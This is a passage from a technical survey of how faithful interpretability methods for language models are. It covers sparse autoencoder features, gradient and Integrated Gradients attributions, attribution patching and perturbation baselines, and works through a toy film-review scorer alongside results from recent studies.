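On the review that names the director without praising the film, the merged feature adds 1 to the logit, so the account credits a property that the scorer does not use. The account still passes one test of agreement, because removing the merged feature from (0, 1) gives (−0.5, 0.5) and lowers the logit from 0 to −1, a drop equal to the feature's share. But this edit fails on validity, because no review can produce a negative entry. If the interventions are changes to the review instead, the account also fails agreement, because deleting the director's name leaves the logit at 0.

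Madsen and colleagues' verdict on SAEs rests on the point that the geometry of reconstruction doesn't imply a causal role. Nativeness, another condition in their longer definition, fits that problem better than agreement does. It requires the attributed variables to be part of the computation that produces the output. The merged feature fails this condition because it is a description fitted to the scorer afterwards, and the scorer never computes it.

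More varied data would only partly solve this. Suppose the SAE also trains on reviews that have only praise or only the director, and has room for three features. It can then keep the two separate features for those reviews and use the merged feature for reviews with both, where it still reduces the total activation from 2 to 1.41. An encoder can do this exactly if the praise feature computes a − b, which makes it active on (1, 0) and inactive on (1, 1). A researcher who looked at a review that praises the film and names the director would then find the praise feature inactive, although only the praise determines the logit.

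### Splitting and absorption in language models

Chanin and colleagues (2024) found this pattern in language models and named it feature absorption. In an example from Paulo and Belrose, an SAE has a general feature for words starting with the letter L and a specific feature for the token "lion". The general feature may then fail to activate on "lion". As in the toy scorer, one feature that covers both facts adds less to the sparsity penalty than two. Anyone who used the general feature to detect words starting with L would miss some of them, in a pattern that a person would not guess.

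Features also change with the size of the dictionary. When researchers train a larger SAE on the same hidden states, one feature of the smaller SAE may split into several more specific ones. Leask and colleagues (2025) trained a "meta-SAE" on the features of an ordinary SAE and found that it broke them down further. They concluded that SAEs do not find canonical units, meaning units that any adequate analysis would have to find. If a feature can always split again, a statement such as "the model has a feature for legal language" reflects the choice of dictionary as well as the model.

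The superposition picture itself may be part of the difficulty. Paulo and Belrose cite evidence that some features are irreducibly nonlinear, so no single direction represents them. SAEs would have to approximate such a feature with several directions, and might do so differently each time.

### Different seeds give different features

Paulo and Belrose tested whether SAEs find one objective set of features by training two SAEs that differed only in the random numbers they started from. Both had 32,768 features, and both saw the same 8 billion tokens from the same layer of Pythia 160M, a small language model, in the same order. An algorithm then paired the features of the two SAEs so that the average similarity between partners was as high as possible. A feature counted as shared if its encoder and decoder weights both picked the same partner, each with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7.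 (Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones.)

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) trained from different random seeds shared only 42% of their features. Among nine such SAEs, about 35% of the features in any one appeared in none of the others. In Llama 3 8B, a larger model, SAEs with about 131,000 features shared 30%. The overlap rose with longer training and fell as the number of features grew.

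Paulo and Belrose had a language model describe each feature and then measured how well the description predicted where the feature was active. Shared features scored higher on average, but many unshared ones also scored well. One unshared feature, which responded to abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, scored 0.865 out of 1, though its closest partner in the other SAE had a similarity of only 0.10. So a single SAE misses features that a person would find meaningful.

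SAEs trained with the older L1 penalty, the sum of activations in the loss above, were more stable across seeds than TopK SAEs at the same sparsity. Earlier studies had found more than 90% overlap between seeds on GPT-2, though with smaller dictionaries. Paulo and Belrose attribute the differences between seeds to the loss having many local minima, so training can settle on different solutions. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) makes the related point in its subtitle that functional behaviour "does not guarantee feature reproducibility".

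Seed dependence counts against a complete inventory of features, but it doesn't show that any particular feature is unfaithful. The separate and merged dictionaries for the toy scorer both rebuild (1, 1) exactly, and both correctly predict how the logit changes when someone removes one of their own features from that state. They divide the state differently, which matters when someone claims that the model itself uses one of those divisions.

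### Known features that SAEs fail to recover

We don't know the true features of a real model, so we can't count how many of them an SAE has found. Korznikov and colleagues therefore generated artificial hidden states from features they had chosen themselves. They drew 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space and made each hidden state a sum of about 20 of them, as superposition predicts. They then trained TopK, BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs on these states, the last of which organises its features in a hierarchy. Each SAE had the correct number of features, 3,200, and the correct sparsity.

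They scored reconstruction by explained variance, which is 1 for perfect reconstruction and 0 for a reconstruction no better than always predicting the average state. They scored recovery by how closely each true direction matched the nearest direction in the SAE.

When all the true features were equally common, BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of them. BatchTopK matched only 3 of the 3,200 features with a similarity above 0.8. TopK recovered 99.9%, so the data contained enough information to identify the features. Good reconstruction by the other three therefore did not show that they had found the features.

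In a more realistic version, some features were active in about 6 of every 100 states and others in about 3 of every million. All four types of autoencoder explained about 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the features and the other three recovered 7–9%, almost all of them among the most common. The loss favours common features because a feature that occurs three times in a million states hardly changes its average. This is a problem for safety work, which often concerns rare behaviour.

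The artificial features occurred independently of each other, unlike those in real text, so Korznikov and colleagues repeated the test on SynthSAEBench, a synthetic benchmark with correlated features. TopK again did best. With 100 active features, the average similarity between a true feature and its nearest match was 0.825 for TopK and between 0.375 and 0.499 for the others. But TopK was the less stable type in Paulo and Belrose's experiments on real models, so its success on artificial data may not extend to them.

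### SAEs with random parts

Korznikov and colleagues tested on a real model whether an SAE that had learned little could score as well as a fully trained one. They trained SAEs with 73,728 features each on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google, and compared them with three baselines. The frozen-decoder baseline fixes the decoder directions at their random initial values and trains only the encoder. The frozen-encoder baseline fixes the encoder weights at their random initial values and trains the decoder and activation thresholds. The soft-frozen-decoder baseline trains the encoder freely but keeps each decoder direction's cosine similarity with its random starting point at 0.8 or more.

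The paper's summary says that the baselines match trained SAEs in interpretability (0.87 against 0.90), sparse probing (0.69 against 0.72) and causal editing (0.73 against 0.72). These figures come from different baselines. The results for BatchTopK SAEs with about 160 active features show the difference:

| SAE | Explained variance | Sparse probing | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
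| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.554 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.641 |

The frozen decoder scored 0.69 in probing, and the soft-frozen decoder scored 0.73 in editing. The paper doesn't name the baseline that scored 0.87, but the soft-frozen BatchTopK SAE scored 0.88. No single baseline comes close on every measure.

The interpretability score is the easiest to match because a feature can score well without having any effect on the model's output. GPT-4o-mini, a language model from OpenAI, read up to 15 texts that strongly activated a feature and wrote a short description of it. Another copy then used the description to guess which of 100 new texts would activate the feature, and the score is its accuracy. Heap and colleagues (2025) even found SAE features in transformers with random weights.

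Sparse probing picks the one feature that best separates texts with a property, such as positive sentiment, from texts without it, and measures how accurately that feature classifies new texts, where guessing scores 0.5. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that the frozen decoder's score may be due to the size of its dictionary, because some of its tens of thousands of random directions will line up with any property by chance. This is a strong reason not to treat a high probing score as evidence that training found the model's own features.

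Causal editing comes closest to a test of faithfulness. Researchers take a statement such as "Paris is in France" and replace some of the feature activations for "Paris" with those for "Tokyo". A good edit makes the model place Paris in Japan but still say that Parisians speak French. The score averages the success of the change and the preservation of everything else, so an edit that did nothing would score about 0.5. On Llama-3-8B, an SAE with a frozen decoder explained none of the variance and still scored 0.485, while the fully trained SAE scored 0.527. The test could hardly distinguish good SAEs from useless ones on that model, and the scores at layer 19 of Gemma-2-2B were just as close. The test did separate them at layer 12, where the frozen decoder scored 0.554, much nearer to the score for doing nothing than to the trained SAE's 0.720.

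Only the soft-frozen decoder matches the trained SAE in editing, and it still learns a great deal. Each of its directions must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting direction, so it can turn by up to 37 degrees. Two random directions in Gemma's 2,304-dimensional space typically have a similarity of about 0.02, but a 37-degree turn can raise a direction's similarity with any target to about 0.6. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that the chance of a given feature lying within reach of any soft-frozen direction is below 10⁻³¹⁵. That rules out an exact match, but not a partial match that an unrestricted encoder could exploit.

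They also tried tighter limits. With a minimum similarity of 0.95, which lets a direction turn by up to 18 degrees, the editing score fell only to 0.681, while comparable random directions that could not move scored 0.562. Small learned changes therefore seem to account for much of the editing score. This fits their observation that early in training, an ordinary SAE's directions move little while its reconstruction improves quickly.

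Korznikov and colleagues compared fully trained SAEs with frozen versions across models, layers and SAE types, with three seeds each. The fully trained SAEs were significantly better in all 30 comparisons of explained variance, 21 of 30 in probing and 20 of 30 in editing. Madsen and colleagues cite the study as showing that random SAEs match trained ones in probing and causal editing, which overstates the result for editing. Korznikov and colleagues describe their study as "a critique of current evaluation methodology, not a verdict against SAEs as a paradigm".

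### Using features to detect and to steer

If SAE features were a model's own units, they should be useful for monitoring and controlling it, but results on such tasks have been disappointing. Korznikov and colleagues cite Kantamneni and colleagues (2025), who tested SAEs for probing, as evidence that SAEs generalise poorly. In March 2025 Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported negative results on practical tasks and said it was giving SAE research lower priority.

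In *AxBench*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) compared SAEs with simpler methods on two open Gemma models. For each layer they studied, they took 500 concepts from the published labels of SAE features, so the SAEs had a feature for every concept. The two tasks were to detect a concept in a text and to steer the model to include the concept in its answer to an unrelated instruction. A language model rated these answers from 0 to 2 for fluency, relevance and use of the concept.

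| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0–2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA (fine-tuning a small set of added weights) | – | 0.615 |
| Difference between average hidden states | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| SAE feature, chosen by its label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE feature, chosen with labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |

Using labelled examples to choose the feature made SAEs nearly as good as probes at detection, but it didn't improve steering. Probes were excellent at detection but poor at steering, as we would expect if information can be decoded from a model without the model using it. Wu and colleagues attribute at least part of the SAEs' poor performance to the automatically generated feature labels, which often describe single words instead of broader ideas.

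Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) followed up this point in *Steering LLMs?* by labelling features using posts from eleven Stack Exchange forums, where users tag their questions with topics such as "baseball". A feature received a tag if it was active mainly on posts with that tag, and they kept only the 50 best matches. On several forums, steering Gemma-2-9B with these features came close to the LoRA score from *AxBench* but stayed below prompting. The labels were also easier, since prompting improved with them too, but SAEs came considerably closer to prompting in how well the answers used the concept.

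Jørgensen and Hansen selected features partly by a score for their influence on the output, and removing that score made only a modest difference. Increasing features chosen only because they were active on a topic also tended to produce that topic. This is evidence against the claim that SAE features have no causal role, but it applies to the best-matched features and is little evidence about a feature picked at random from the dictionary.

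Steering also tests something narrower than whether the model uses a feature. To steer, Jørgensen and Hansen set the activation of feature j to a chosen value α, rebuild the hidden state, and add back the error. The error cancels the imperfect reconstruction, so the new state is

h + (α − z_j) d_j.

Feature steering adds a multiple of one direction to the old state, as steering with a probe does. If the model then talks about baseball, the direction can cause talk of baseball at that strength. Whether the model relies on the direction in ordinary text depends on what happens at ordinary activations. The researchers, who call feature steering "controlled damage", tried values of α from 100 to 575 and chose whichever gave the best ratings, which doesn't ensure that the activation stays within the range where validity holds.

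### What the error carries

The error matters for explanation as well as for steering. The fully trained SAE in Korznikov and colleagues' table leaves about 15% of the variance unexplained, but that figure doesn't measure how much of the model's behaviour depends on the missing part. In the toy scorer, the error determines the logit on any review that has only one of the two properties. For example, on a review that names the director without praise, the feature adds 1 and the error subtracts 1, so an explanation that listed only features would get the answer wrong.

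Some researchers therefore include the SAE's reconstruction error in the explanation. Marks and colleagues traced how SAE features in one layer affect features in later layers, and treated the error at each point as an "error node" in the network. Removing these nodes from the residual stream, the running total that each layer reads and adds to, did much more damage than removing them elsewhere. So the features alone did not carry all the information the model needed.

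In 2025 Anthropic's researchers extended this approach with attribution graphs. For a particular prompt, they replace parts of the model with transcoders, relatives of SAEs that use sparse features to imitate what a part of the network computes from its input. They add error nodes so that the replacement gives exactly the same output as the original. The graph shows which features contributed to which others and to the answer, and the researchers test these connections by changing the corresponding features in the original model.

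Attribution graphs address two of the weaknesses above. They use transcoders, which learn to imitate a computation, whereas an SAE only rebuilds a state, and intervention tests can show that a claimed influence is wrong. Their error nodes also show what the graph leaves unexplained. Madsen and colleagues require something similar in their coverage condition, which says an explanation must account for at least a set share of the prediction and report the rest. Error nodes do not limit how much is left unexplained, and if most of the influence on an answer passes through them, the graph explains little. The graphs also hold fixed the model's attention patterns, which determine which earlier tokens each token draws on, so they do not explain why the model attended to one word and not another.

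### Features as hypotheses

Paulo and Belrose mention a study that tried to make SAEs more reliable by training two TopK SAEs from different seeds while forcing their features to align, which improved the SAEs. Korznikov and colleagues recommend that anyone proposing a new type of SAE train the frozen baselines alongside it and compare them on each measure separately. Clearly beating the baselines would be better evidence of learned features than a high score alone, but it would still not show that the model computes with those features.

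Another response is to drop the claim that SAE features are the model's units and use SAEs to generate hypotheses. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) cites two 2025 papers by Movva, Peng and colleagues that do this. In the title of one, they recommend using SAEs to discover unknown concepts, "not to act on known concepts". Suppose an SAE feature is active mostly on reviews that mention the film's length, and such reviews tend to be negative. A researcher can then count how often reviews that mention length are negative in a fresh sample. The accuracy of that count doesn't depend on whether any model uses the feature, and training the SAE with a different seed would at worst have suggested a different hypothesis.

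## Does a gradient tell you what removing an input would do?

Removing a word and running the model again shows exactly what that removal does, but each removal needs its own run. A gradient takes less computation when there are many words to score, because one forward pass and one backward pass give the slope of the logit with respect to every input. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025) describes the gradient as an approximation of the effect of removal, and notes that even the gradient takes considerable extra computation and memory.

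Madsen and colleagues conclude that gradient methods violate agreement, because they measure sensitivity to tiny changes while people usually want to know about large ones. How serious this is depends on the score and on how nonlinear the model is.

### Three scores built from slopes

Write f(x) for the logit as a function of the inputs x1, x2 and so on. The plain gradient scores input i by

∂f/∂xᵢ,

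the slope of the logit in xᵢ with the other inputs held fixed. Gradient times input multiplies this by the input's value:

xᵢ · ∂f/∂xᵢ.

This estimates how far the logit would fall if xᵢ went all the way to zero, assuming that the slope stays the same throughout. Integrated Gradients, which Sundararajan, Taly and Yan proposed in 2017, drops that assumption. It starts from a baseline x′ and moves all the inputs together in a straight line to x:

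IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ (x′ + α(x − x′)) dα.

The integral is the average slope along the line, and the factor in front is the change in input i from its baseline value. The best-known property of Integrated Gradients is that the scores add up to f(x) − f(x′), the difference between the model's outputs at the input and at the baseline. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) call this property completeness in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*.

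A language model represents each token as a list of numbers called an embedding, so researchers take a slope for each number. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026), a survey, gives two common ways to reduce these slopes to one score. One is their norm, the length of the vector they form, which is never negative and so can't show whether the token raised or lowered the logit. The other is gradient times input, which multiplies each slope by the matching number in the embedding and adds up the products.

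### The two words of praise again

The film-review scorer's logit is f = 2 · min(1, x1 + x2). To take slopes, we have to let x1 and x2 vary smoothly between 0 and 1, although a real review either contains the word "excellent" or doesn't. The logit stops rising once x1 + x2 reaches 1, and for the review with both words the sum is 2. The slope is therefore 0 for each word, so gradient times input is also 0.

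For Integrated Gradients, take the review with neither word as the baseline. At the point α along the line, x1 and x2 both equal α, so their sum is 2α. The slope for x1 is 2 while 2α is below 1 and 0 after that, which gives

IG₁ = (1 − 0) · (∫₀^½ 2 dα + ∫_½^1 0 dα) = 1.

The same calculation gives 1 for "superb". The director's name gets 0, and the scores add up to the whole logit, 2.

| Removed from the review | Observed drop in logit | Gradient times input predicts | Integrated Gradients predicts |
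|---|---|---|---|
| "excellent" | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| "superb" | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| both words | 2 | 0 | 2 |

The gradient correctly predicts the effect of removing either word alone but not both, and Integrated Gradients does the reverse. The gradient is also correct for small changes, since weakening "excellent" from 1 to 0.9 does nothing, but Integrated Gradients still gives that word a positive score. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that methods like Integrated Gradients can do worse than the plain gradient at predicting the effect of small changes.

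In a review with neither word, both slopes are 2. They correctly predict the effect of inserting one word, but they predict a rise of 4 for inserting both, when the actual rise is 2. In a review with only "excellent", x1 + x2 is 1, the point where the logit levels off. The slope there is 2 if x1 falls and 0 if it rises, so the gradient doesn't exist, and software has to return a value chosen by convention.

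### How far a slope can be trusted

Saturation can also occur on a smooth curve. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) gives an example with one input, x = 1, and output 1 − e^(−5x). Setting the input to zero lowers the output by 0.993, but the slope at x = 1 is 0.034, so gradient times input understates the effect about thirtyfold. Integrated Gradients gets this case right, because with only one input the average slope times the distance is the total change. In practice, a computer estimates that average from a limited number of points. Taking the slope at the end of each of ten equal steps gives 0.77, and a single step gives 0.034 again.

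A standard result from calculus is that if a model's slope changes by at most β per unit of distance, a straight-line estimate over a distance d is wrong by at most βd²/2. The estimate is therefore within a tolerance ξ for any change no longer than √(2ξ/β). A linear model has β = 0, so its gradient predicts the effect of every removal exactly, including removing several inputs at once. The toy scorer has a corner where its slope jumps, so no finite β bounds the change in slope.

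This is what Madsen and colleagues mean when they say the model must be approximately linear over the change a person cares about. Ordinary training doesn't reward that, and someone who receives a finished model may have no way to tell how nearly linear it is overall. For a single prediction, though, they can remove a few words, run the model again and compare the change in output with the gradient's estimate.

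Madsen and colleagues name robustness off the data manifold as an alternative condition, citing work by Srinivas and colleagues from 2022 and 2023. The data manifold is the thin region that realistic inputs occupy among all the inputs a model could receive. If the output hardly responds to steps that leave this region, the gradient mostly reflects how real inputs differ from each other. It then contains less noise from directions that never occur in practice, though this alone doesn't make it accurate for a change as large as removing a whole word.

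If the intervention family consists of tiny changes, the gradient satisfies agreement almost by definition. But a language model trains on whole tokens, and no text produces an embedding slightly different from a word's own, so these changes fail on validity. Integrated Gradients has a similar problem because it averages gradients at mixtures of the input and the baseline that did not occur in training.

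### Changing the gradient without changing the predictions

Srinivas and Fleuret pointed out in 2021 that a classifier's predictions don't determine the gradients of its logits. Softmax gives output y the probability

p_y = e^(f_y) / (e^(f_1) + e^(f_2) + …).

Adding the same function g(x) to every logit leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged for every input, because the factor e^(g(x)) appears in both the numerator and denominator and cancels. The training loss depends only on the probabilities, so it doesn't change either. But the gradient of each logit changes by the gradient of g, which can be anything.

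We can change the toy scorer's gradients without changing the effect of removing any input. Suppose we give it a second output, "negative", with a logit fixed at 0, and add (10/2π) · sin(2πx3) to both logits. In a real review x3 is 0 or 1, where the sine wave is 0, so both logits stay the same. But the slope of the wave at x3 = 1 is 10, so the director's name now has a gradient of 10 while the words of praise have 0.

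Researchers can avoid this trick by taking the gradient of something that a shared shift can't alter, such as the difference between two logits or the logarithm of a probability, but the underlying problem remains. Adding the wave to only the "positive" logit still leaves the probabilities for every possible review unchanged, because the wave is 0 at both values that x3 can take. Yet the slope of the log-probability at x3 = 1 is now about 1.2, for a name that has no effect on any prediction.

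We don't expect ordinary training to produce a sine wave like this. But the example shows that no amount of observing a model's behaviour on real inputs determines its gradient unless we also know something about how smoothly the model behaves between those inputs.

### When a gradient is informative

Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) prove a formal version of this in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*. They consider someone who knows which class of functions the model belongs to and what it predicts for one input. They call an explanation informative if it leaves this person with a strictly less complex set of candidate functions, where complexity is the set's ability to fit random labels.

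For linear functions with bounded coefficients, the gradient is informative because the prediction and gradient together determine the function exactly. It is uninformative if the functions may deviate slightly from a straight line, or if they can be any differentiable functions with outputs between −1 and 1. Günther and colleagues prove this by taking the function in the class that best fits a set of random labels and bending it in a tiny region around the input until its gradient there matches the reported one. Its values at the labelled points don't change, so knowing the gradient doesn't reduce the class's ability to fit random labels.

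The gradient becomes informative if we limit both how steep the functions can be and how fast their slope can change (the β in the error bound above). Limiting steepness alone isn't enough. Günther and colleagues also show that a developer can instead leave the class of functions broad and attach a guarantee to the explanation. The guarantee states a radius r around the input and a limit on how fast the gradient changes within it. It would cover removing a word only if the baseline lies within that radius.

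The theorem shows that a gradient alone supports no conclusion about other inputs, so any such conclusion needs a further premise. It doesn't show that the gradients of a trained network are useless, because ordinary training produces networks that are far from arbitrary differentiable functions. The theorem also concerns only tables of continuous data, and "informative" requires only some reduction in complexity, however small. Günther and colleagues expect the result to extend to gradients smoothed over a small area, but say that Integrated Gradients might behave differently because its path extends further.

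They connect the theorem to a pattern in image classification. Gradients of ordinary image models often look like noise, whereas gradients of models trained to resist small disturbances often make sense to people. That only makes the gradients plausible as explanations, but these models' gradients are also less erratic, as the theorem requires.

This erratic behaviour is why saliency maps, or heat-maps of gradients, can be unstable. Two nearly identical inputs with the same prediction can have very different maps. *GrAInS* (2025), which uses gradients to decide how to steer language models, lists SmoothGrad as one remedy. SmoothGrad adds random noise to the input many times and averages the gradients. This makes the map less noisy but isn't enough to fix saturation. For the review with both words of praise, noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 on each input brings x1 + x2 below 1 only about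 8% of the time, so SmoothGrad gives each word a score of about 0.16. Removing one word actually leaves the output unchanged, and removing both lowers it by 2.

### Swapping activations by gradient

Researchers who study the inside of language models use the same approximation on a larger scale. In activation patching, they copy in one component's activation from a run on a slightly different prompt, say with another name, and measure how some output score M changes. If a is the original activation and a + δ is the copied one, the effect is

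Δ = M(a + δ) − M(a).

Every component needs its own run, and a model may have tens of thousands of them per layer. Attribution patching estimates all the effects from one backward pass, as

Δ̂ = ∇M · δ,

the slope of the score with respect to the activation, multiplied by the size of the swap.

In the toy scorer, suppose we patch a review containing both words of praise with values from a review containing neither. Patching the hidden entry a changes it from 1 to 0. The slope is 2, so attribution patching predicts that the logit will fall by 2, which is exactly right because the logit is linear in a. Patching x1 and x2 together has the same effect on the logit, but attribution patching predicts no change. The estimate fails for the words because the levelling-off happens between them and a.

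Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, find the same dependence in real models. They split the error into two parts:

Δ − Δ̂ = ½ δᵀHδ + remainder,

where H holds the second derivatives of the score, which describe how its slope changes as the activation changes. Earlier corrections had used the curvature of the patched component itself. Zhang and Wang found that the curvature of the whole network downstream was 2 to 66 times larger and almost uncorrelated with it. Correcting the estimates with the local curvature gave errors above 750%, which was worse than not correcting them.

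Across 14 combinations of model and task, the average error of plain attribution patching on the five components with the largest true effects ran from 7% to 69% of the range of true effects. A further test added the curvature term, either once or at each of five steps from a to a + δ.

| Model and task | Attribution patching (%) | One curvature correction (%) | Five smaller corrections (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
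| Llama-3.1-8B, choosing the right name | 19.8 | 8.4 | 3.5 |
| Pythia-410M, choosing the right name | 22.3 | 47.5 | 18.0 |
| Gemma-2-9B, completing a fact | 60.8 | 57.0 | 56.9 |
| Pythia-410M, completing a fact | 68.7 | 65.6 | 64.4 |

On Llama the correction removes most of the error. For names on Pythia a single correction overshoots and increases the error, because the swap is too large for the curvature at the starting point to predict its effect. For facts the correction hardly reduces the error. Zhang and Wang also tried integrating the gradient along each component's own path. With enough steps this must give the true effect, but ten steps on Gemma-2-2B's factual task still left an error of 41%, probably because the score changes abruptly somewhere along the path.

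Errors of this size can change which components a researcher names as responsible. In GPT-2, one attention head (a part of the network that draws information from earlier tokens) ranked seventh by its true effect on a name task. Attribution patching understated that effect by a factor of 4.4 and ranked the head 27th. The curvature correction moved it up to twelfth.

Zhang and Wang also propose a warning sign, the size of the curvature term divided by the size of the estimate. On Pythia-410M, a threshold of 0.3 caught 89% of the components whose error exceeded 50%. But it flagged 40% of all components, and only 36% of those flagged had errors that large. In the toy scorer, the region around the review with both words is flat, so the curvature there is also 0 and a single correction adds nothing. Five smaller steps would find 1.6 of the missing 2, because some of them start below the corner.

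### Small attention weights and shared errors

Attention is one place where flat regions occur in real models. A head computes a score for each earlier token and turns the scores into weights with a softmax. If a token's weight is 0.001, the slope of that weight with respect to its score is also about 0.001. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) gives the rule that a small weight α becomes large only once its score rises by about log(1/α), which here is 6.9. A rise of that size takes the weight to about 0.5, but extrapolating from the slope gives only 0.008. The gradient therefore gives almost no sign that the head could switch its attention to that token. Kramár and colleagues identified this problem in 2024.

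Averaging over many prompts doesn't reliably remove the errors. Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, found that in GPT-2 four components carried 80% of the total error and that a component's error tended to recur in the same direction from prompt to prompt. Using this regularity, they measured a few effects exactly and adjusted the rest, which cut the error of the average effects by 75% to 79% for factual completions. On the name task with Qwen2.5-7B, the same procedure raised the error by 52%, so errors learned on some prompts may not carry over to others.

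The approximation can also fail almost completely. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) compared the two kinds of patching in π0.5, a model that controls a robot from images and written instructions. The correlation between their results was 0.089, statistically indistinguishable from zero. For changes to directions in the instructions, attribution patching predicted the largest positive effect of any kind of change, but the measured effect was negative. The paper concludes that the reliability of attribution patching depends on the model.

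### Gradient scores against actual removals

Results on recent language models are similarly mixed for scores on individual positions in a text. In *Interpreting Model Reasoning through Behavioral Counterfactuals*, Im, Oldfield and colleagues (2026) trained a small module to edit a model's hidden states so that it would respond as if someone had added or removed a suggestion in the prompt. They scored each edit with Integrated Gradients, then removed one edit at a time and measured the effect. The median rank correlation between score and effect was 0.58 for Gemma-4-E4B-it and 0.68 for DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B.

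Those figures are far better than chance, but Im and colleagues calculated each correlation over ten edits, the five with the highest scores and five chosen at random. Such a mixture of extreme and typical cases is easier to rank than a full text. The size of an edit alone, with no gradient, already gave correlations of 0.36 and 0.53.

*ICE* (Basu and Chakraborty, 2026) tested scores for words on seven language models and four English tasks. It kept the 20% of tokens with the highest scores, deleted the rest, and measured how much of the original prediction remained. It then compared the result with 50 random sets of the same number of tokens. A win rate of 50% against the random sets means the scores chose tokens no better than chance.

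Gradient scores beat random tokens less than half the time in 14 of the 28 combinations of model and task, compared with 4 for scores based on attention weights. Most of the 14 were close to 50%, and only two were below 40%. In the worst cases, the gradient gave its highest scores to function words at the start of a sentence, such as "a", rather than to the words that expressed the sentiment. Results also varied widely between models. On a task about whether one sentence follows from another, gradient scores beat random tokens 97.2% of the time for a version of Llama 3.1 but only 29.5% of the time for GPT-2. The same formula can therefore be reliable for one model and misleading for another, and the scores alone don't show which.

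Deleting four-fifths of a text is a much larger change than removing one word, so these win rates don't directly test the prediction from gradient times input. They also don't show how much of the damage comes from broken text. Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, identify another distortion in tests that keep each token with a probability equal to its score. A method with higher average scores keeps more of the text and may look better for that reason alone. Huang and Chan rescale the scores so that every method keeps the same expected number of words. On Llama and Mistral models, their own gradient-based method then did well when the test removed high-scoring words, but no method was consistently best when the test kept them.

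## What does removing an input measure if the model never saw it missing?

Perturbation methods change the input and measure the effect on the output, which a gradient only estimates. But someone has to choose how to represent a missing word, and the model will produce an output for the altered input even if its training data contained nothing similar. Madsen and colleagues conclude that these methods violate validity because the usual replacements are out of distribution. Whether a given replacement is out of distribution depends on the model's training data.

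### Occlusion, LIME and SHAP

Occlusion replaces one word with a baseline value, runs the model, and scores the word by the drop in the logit:

αᵢ = ℓ(x) − ℓ(x without word i).

Madsen and colleagues define input attribution with this formula, but only for models trained on inputs with that position missing. For the film review that contains both "excellent" and "superb", occlusion gives each word a score of 0.

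LIME (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) removes random sets of words, runs the model on each altered text, and fits a linear model that predicts the logit from which words are present. The fit gives more weight to texts closer to the original, and its coefficients are the words' scores. If only the two words of praise can be removed, the review has four versions, with a logit of 0 when both words are missing and 2 otherwise. If all four versions count equally, each word scores 1. If the weight halves with every word removed, each scores 2/3. As the weight of the version with neither word shrinks towards zero, so do both scores.

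SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced in 2017, takes its weights from a rule that Shapley proposed in 1953 for sharing a payoff among players. Let v(S) be the model's output when only the inputs in the set S are present. Add the inputs one at a time, credit each with the change it causes when it arrives, and average over every possible order. With two inputs there are two orders, so the first input's score is

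φ₁ = ½ [v({1}) − v(∅)] + ½ [v({1, 2}) − v({2})].

The score for "excellent" is ½(2 − 0) + ½(2 − 2) = 1, and "superb" also gets 1. With n inputs, the difference v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) gets the weight |S|!(n − |S| − 1)!/n!. The scores always add up to the output with all inputs present minus the output with none present.

The number of sets doubles with each extra input, so computing SHAP this way is impractical for a long text. KernelSHAP, the usual approximation, samples sets of inputs and solves a weighted regression much like LIME's. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* describes a method that learns from a collection of ablations how much weight to give each attention head. It then scores new texts from their attention weights, and it reliably performs as well as methods that run many ablations while using far less compute. But because it learns from ablations, its scores inherit any distortion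 in those ablations.

### What stands in for a missing word

All three methods need a definition of "absent", and each of the usual ones can produce inputs unlike those the model was trained on. A zero vector is not the embedding of any word in the vocabulary. Padding tokens appear in training to bring texts to equal length, but engineers normally make the model ignore them, so it has not seen an active one in mid-sentence. A random token has a genuine embedding, but it can produce unnatural text such as "the film was bicycle", and it adds a meaning of its own. An average over the dataset may match no real case. If half of all reviews contain "excellent", the average of x1 is 0.5, a value that no review has.

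Deleting a word avoids choosing a replacement value, but it moves every later word to a new position and may leave a broken sentence. Images have another problem, because some regions already look like the baseline. If a brain scan contains a black patch, painting that patch black changes nothing, so it scores 0 however much the classifier relies on it.

Published work on language models chooses what stands in for a missing input by convention. *DeltaTrace* (2026), a method for attributing a model's response to words in its prompt, uses the embedding of the token that marks the end of a text. *Explanations of Large Language Models Explain Language Representations in the Brain* (2025) used its software library's default baseline for Integrated Gradients, and for another method replaced every token with token 0, the first entry in the vocabulary.

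When a model generates text, its own earlier words are also inputs, which raises the question of which words to remove. *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models* (2026) shows that one attribution method gives different maps depending on whether the aim is to explain the next token or something broader. *DeltaTrace* masks words in the prompt while holding the written response fixed. If that response already mentions the key fact, it may remain easy to predict without the prompt, so a prompt word can score low even though it led the model to mention that fact.

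### A review with neither word of praise

Suppose every review in the training set contained "excellent", "superb" or both. Model A is the toy scorer. Model B is identical except that its logit is −3 for a review with neither word.

| Words of praise in the review | In the training set? | Logit of model A | Logit of model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| both | yes | 2 | 2 |
| only "excellent" | yes | 2 | 2 |
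| only "superb" | yes | 2 | 2 |
| neither | no | 0 | −3 |

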